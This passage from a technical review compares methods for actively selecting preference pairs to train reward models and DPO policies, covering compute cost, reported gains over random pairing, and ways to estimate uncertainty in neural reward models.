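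The active method took 181 seconds per cycle of querying and updating, 20.2 times as long as the 9 seconds for random pairs. The extra time is hard to justify when an AI judge supplies labels almost for free, but it matters less with human labellers. If an hour on the processor costs $4, the extra time costs about 19 cents per cycle, less than a physician would charge for a single label.

Oh and colleagues tested one heuristic on models of up to 7 billion parameters, but none of the optimal-design criteria. Unlike those criteria, the heuristic does not estimate uncertainty about the reward, and it favours pairs whose winner the policy already predicts with confidence. If the policy gives one response a 95% chance of winning and the judge picks it, DPO weights that pair's update by 5%, compared with 50% for an even pair. A D-optimal rule with Bradley–Terry weights would give such predictable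 pairs lower priority. The results are a good reason to include random pairs in every comparison, but they give little reason to reject the optimal-design criteria.

### Why other studies found gains

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, report that active selection with as little as one sixth of the labels matched or beat standard ways of building a preference data set. They also favour pairs with a large predicted difference, but from a very different pool, in which 30 language models from 12 families answer each prompt and the quality of the answers varies widely. An ensemble of small networks predicts the reward of each answer and its uncertainty. One of their two new rules draws two plausible reward functions and pairs the best answer under one with the worst under the other. The other picks the pair with the largest plausible difference in reward.

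Both rules beat random pairs on average, and they also beat a rule that selects pairs only by uncertainty. The gain therefore seems to come largely from the contrast between a good answer and a bad one, which is useful for DPO, and less from learning the reward efficiently. One baseline needs no labels. It pairs answers from a large and a small Qwen model and assumes that the large model's answer is better, which works well for DPO but less well for other training methods. An information matrix does not measure how useful a pair is for a particular training method.

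In Oh and colleagues' experiments, all the responses to a prompt came from the same policy. They were probably much closer in quality, so a selection rule had less room to improve on random choice. Random pairs from such a pool also match the policy's own distribution, where a misspecified reward has the smallest average error.

Xu and colleagues also found gains from selecting comparisons by uncertainty, in a different setting. They trained a preference model, which scores pairs directly, on about 6,800 labelled pairs. During policy training, they sent the most uncertain comparisons to DeepSeek-R1, a much slower judge, and compared this with sending about as many chosen at random.

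| Comparisons sent to the judge | Test | Uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7% | Accuracy, RM-Bench | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 44.1% | Accuracy, RM-Bench | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| About 18% | Policy's win rate, Arena-Hard | 29.8% | 28.5% |
| About 18% | Policy's win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) | 26.5% | 26.0% |

The advantage is clear in accuracy but much smaller for the trained policy. The setting suits active selection because many pairs are unlike the few thousand the model was trained on, and a better judge is available for those pairs. The judge's answers were used directly in the policy update and not to retrain the preference model, so this tests uncertainty estimates more than it tests a labelling design.

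In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025), Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos found that pairing responses as in a Swiss chess tournament, guided by approximate information gain, beat random pairing when labels were scarce. They measured how well the labels revealed preferences, not how well a policy trained on them performed. Han and colleagues reported gains for trained language-model policies, but only against arbitrary selections from a file. The ActiveDPO results are harder to reconcile with those of Oh and colleagues, because ActiveDPO usually beat a random baseline using models of similar size and responses from the current policy. It does estimate uncertainty, from gradients, which may explain the difference.

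### Uncertainty estimates for neural reward models

For a linear reward, zᵀM⁻¹z gives the uncertainty of a comparison. Most of the adaptive rules in the earlier sections need such a formula, and the main practical obstacle to using them is that a neural reward model has none. A full covariance matrix for 8 billion parameters would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Restricting the matrix to a last layer with 4,096 weights reduces this to a manageable 17 million, but treats the features as fixed.

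Ensembles avoid the matrix by training several models and measuring how much their predictions differ. Training the models separately takes a lot of compute, so Melikidze and colleagues put several small networks on top of one frozen language model. These networks add little compute, but their predictions cannot differ from one another when the frozen model represents two responses identically, and a warning would be most useful in those cases. Dropout needs only one network, but *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Bıyık, 2026) cites several studies in which it approximated the true uncertainty poorly.

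Preference labels also make uncertainty harder to measure. Two reward models that differ only by a constant five points on one prompt agree on every comparison, yet an ensemble of the two appears very uncertain about each response to that prompt. Xu and colleagues therefore argue that uncertainty about a single response's reward is not well defined when the data are preferences, and they estimate uncertainty for pairs instead. A team that uses an ensemble should likewise measure how much the predicted differences between responses vary across its models, rather than how much the individual scores vary.

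Their uncertainty estimate uses the classical Bradley–Terry information matrix, with features from a neural network. After training, they freeze the network, pass through the data once more and add up p(1 − p)φφᵀ over the labelled pairs, where φ is now a vector of random features of the whole pair. The preference model was less accurate when this uncertainty was higher, and uncertainty was higher on unfamiliar benchmarks than on the training data.

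Zhou and Bıyık keep a distribution over the network's weights but confine it to a few directions:

1. Train the network briefly on a small set of labels and record how its weights move.
2. Find the main directions of that movement, and treat the weights as a fixed starting point plus a combination of these directions.
3. Keep a normal distribution over the combination and update it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an uncertain quantity from noisy measurements.
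4. Draw many sets of weights from the distribution, use them to estimate the expected information gain of each available question, and ask the best one.

If the subspace has 100 dimensions, the covariance matrix has only 10,000 entries. On simulated control tasks, the method needed no more labels than four common alternatives and ran much faster. Its calibration, or how closely its confidence matched its accuracy, was at least as good. The policies trained on its rewards were competitive with those from the other methods but not clearly better. Zhou and Bıyık did not test language models, and a subspace chosen from early training may leave out a direction that matters later.

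The rules differ in how much they depend on uncertainty estimates. An unweighted D-optimal design needs only feature vectors, so poor uncertainty estimates do not affect it. Gap-weighted designs depend on correctly determining when a confidence interval excludes zero, and value of information is very sensitive to overconfidence. Before relying on either, a team can label a few hundred random pairs and check whether the reward model is wrong more often on pairs where its estimated uncertainty is high. If it isn't, random selection takes less work and is probably just as good.
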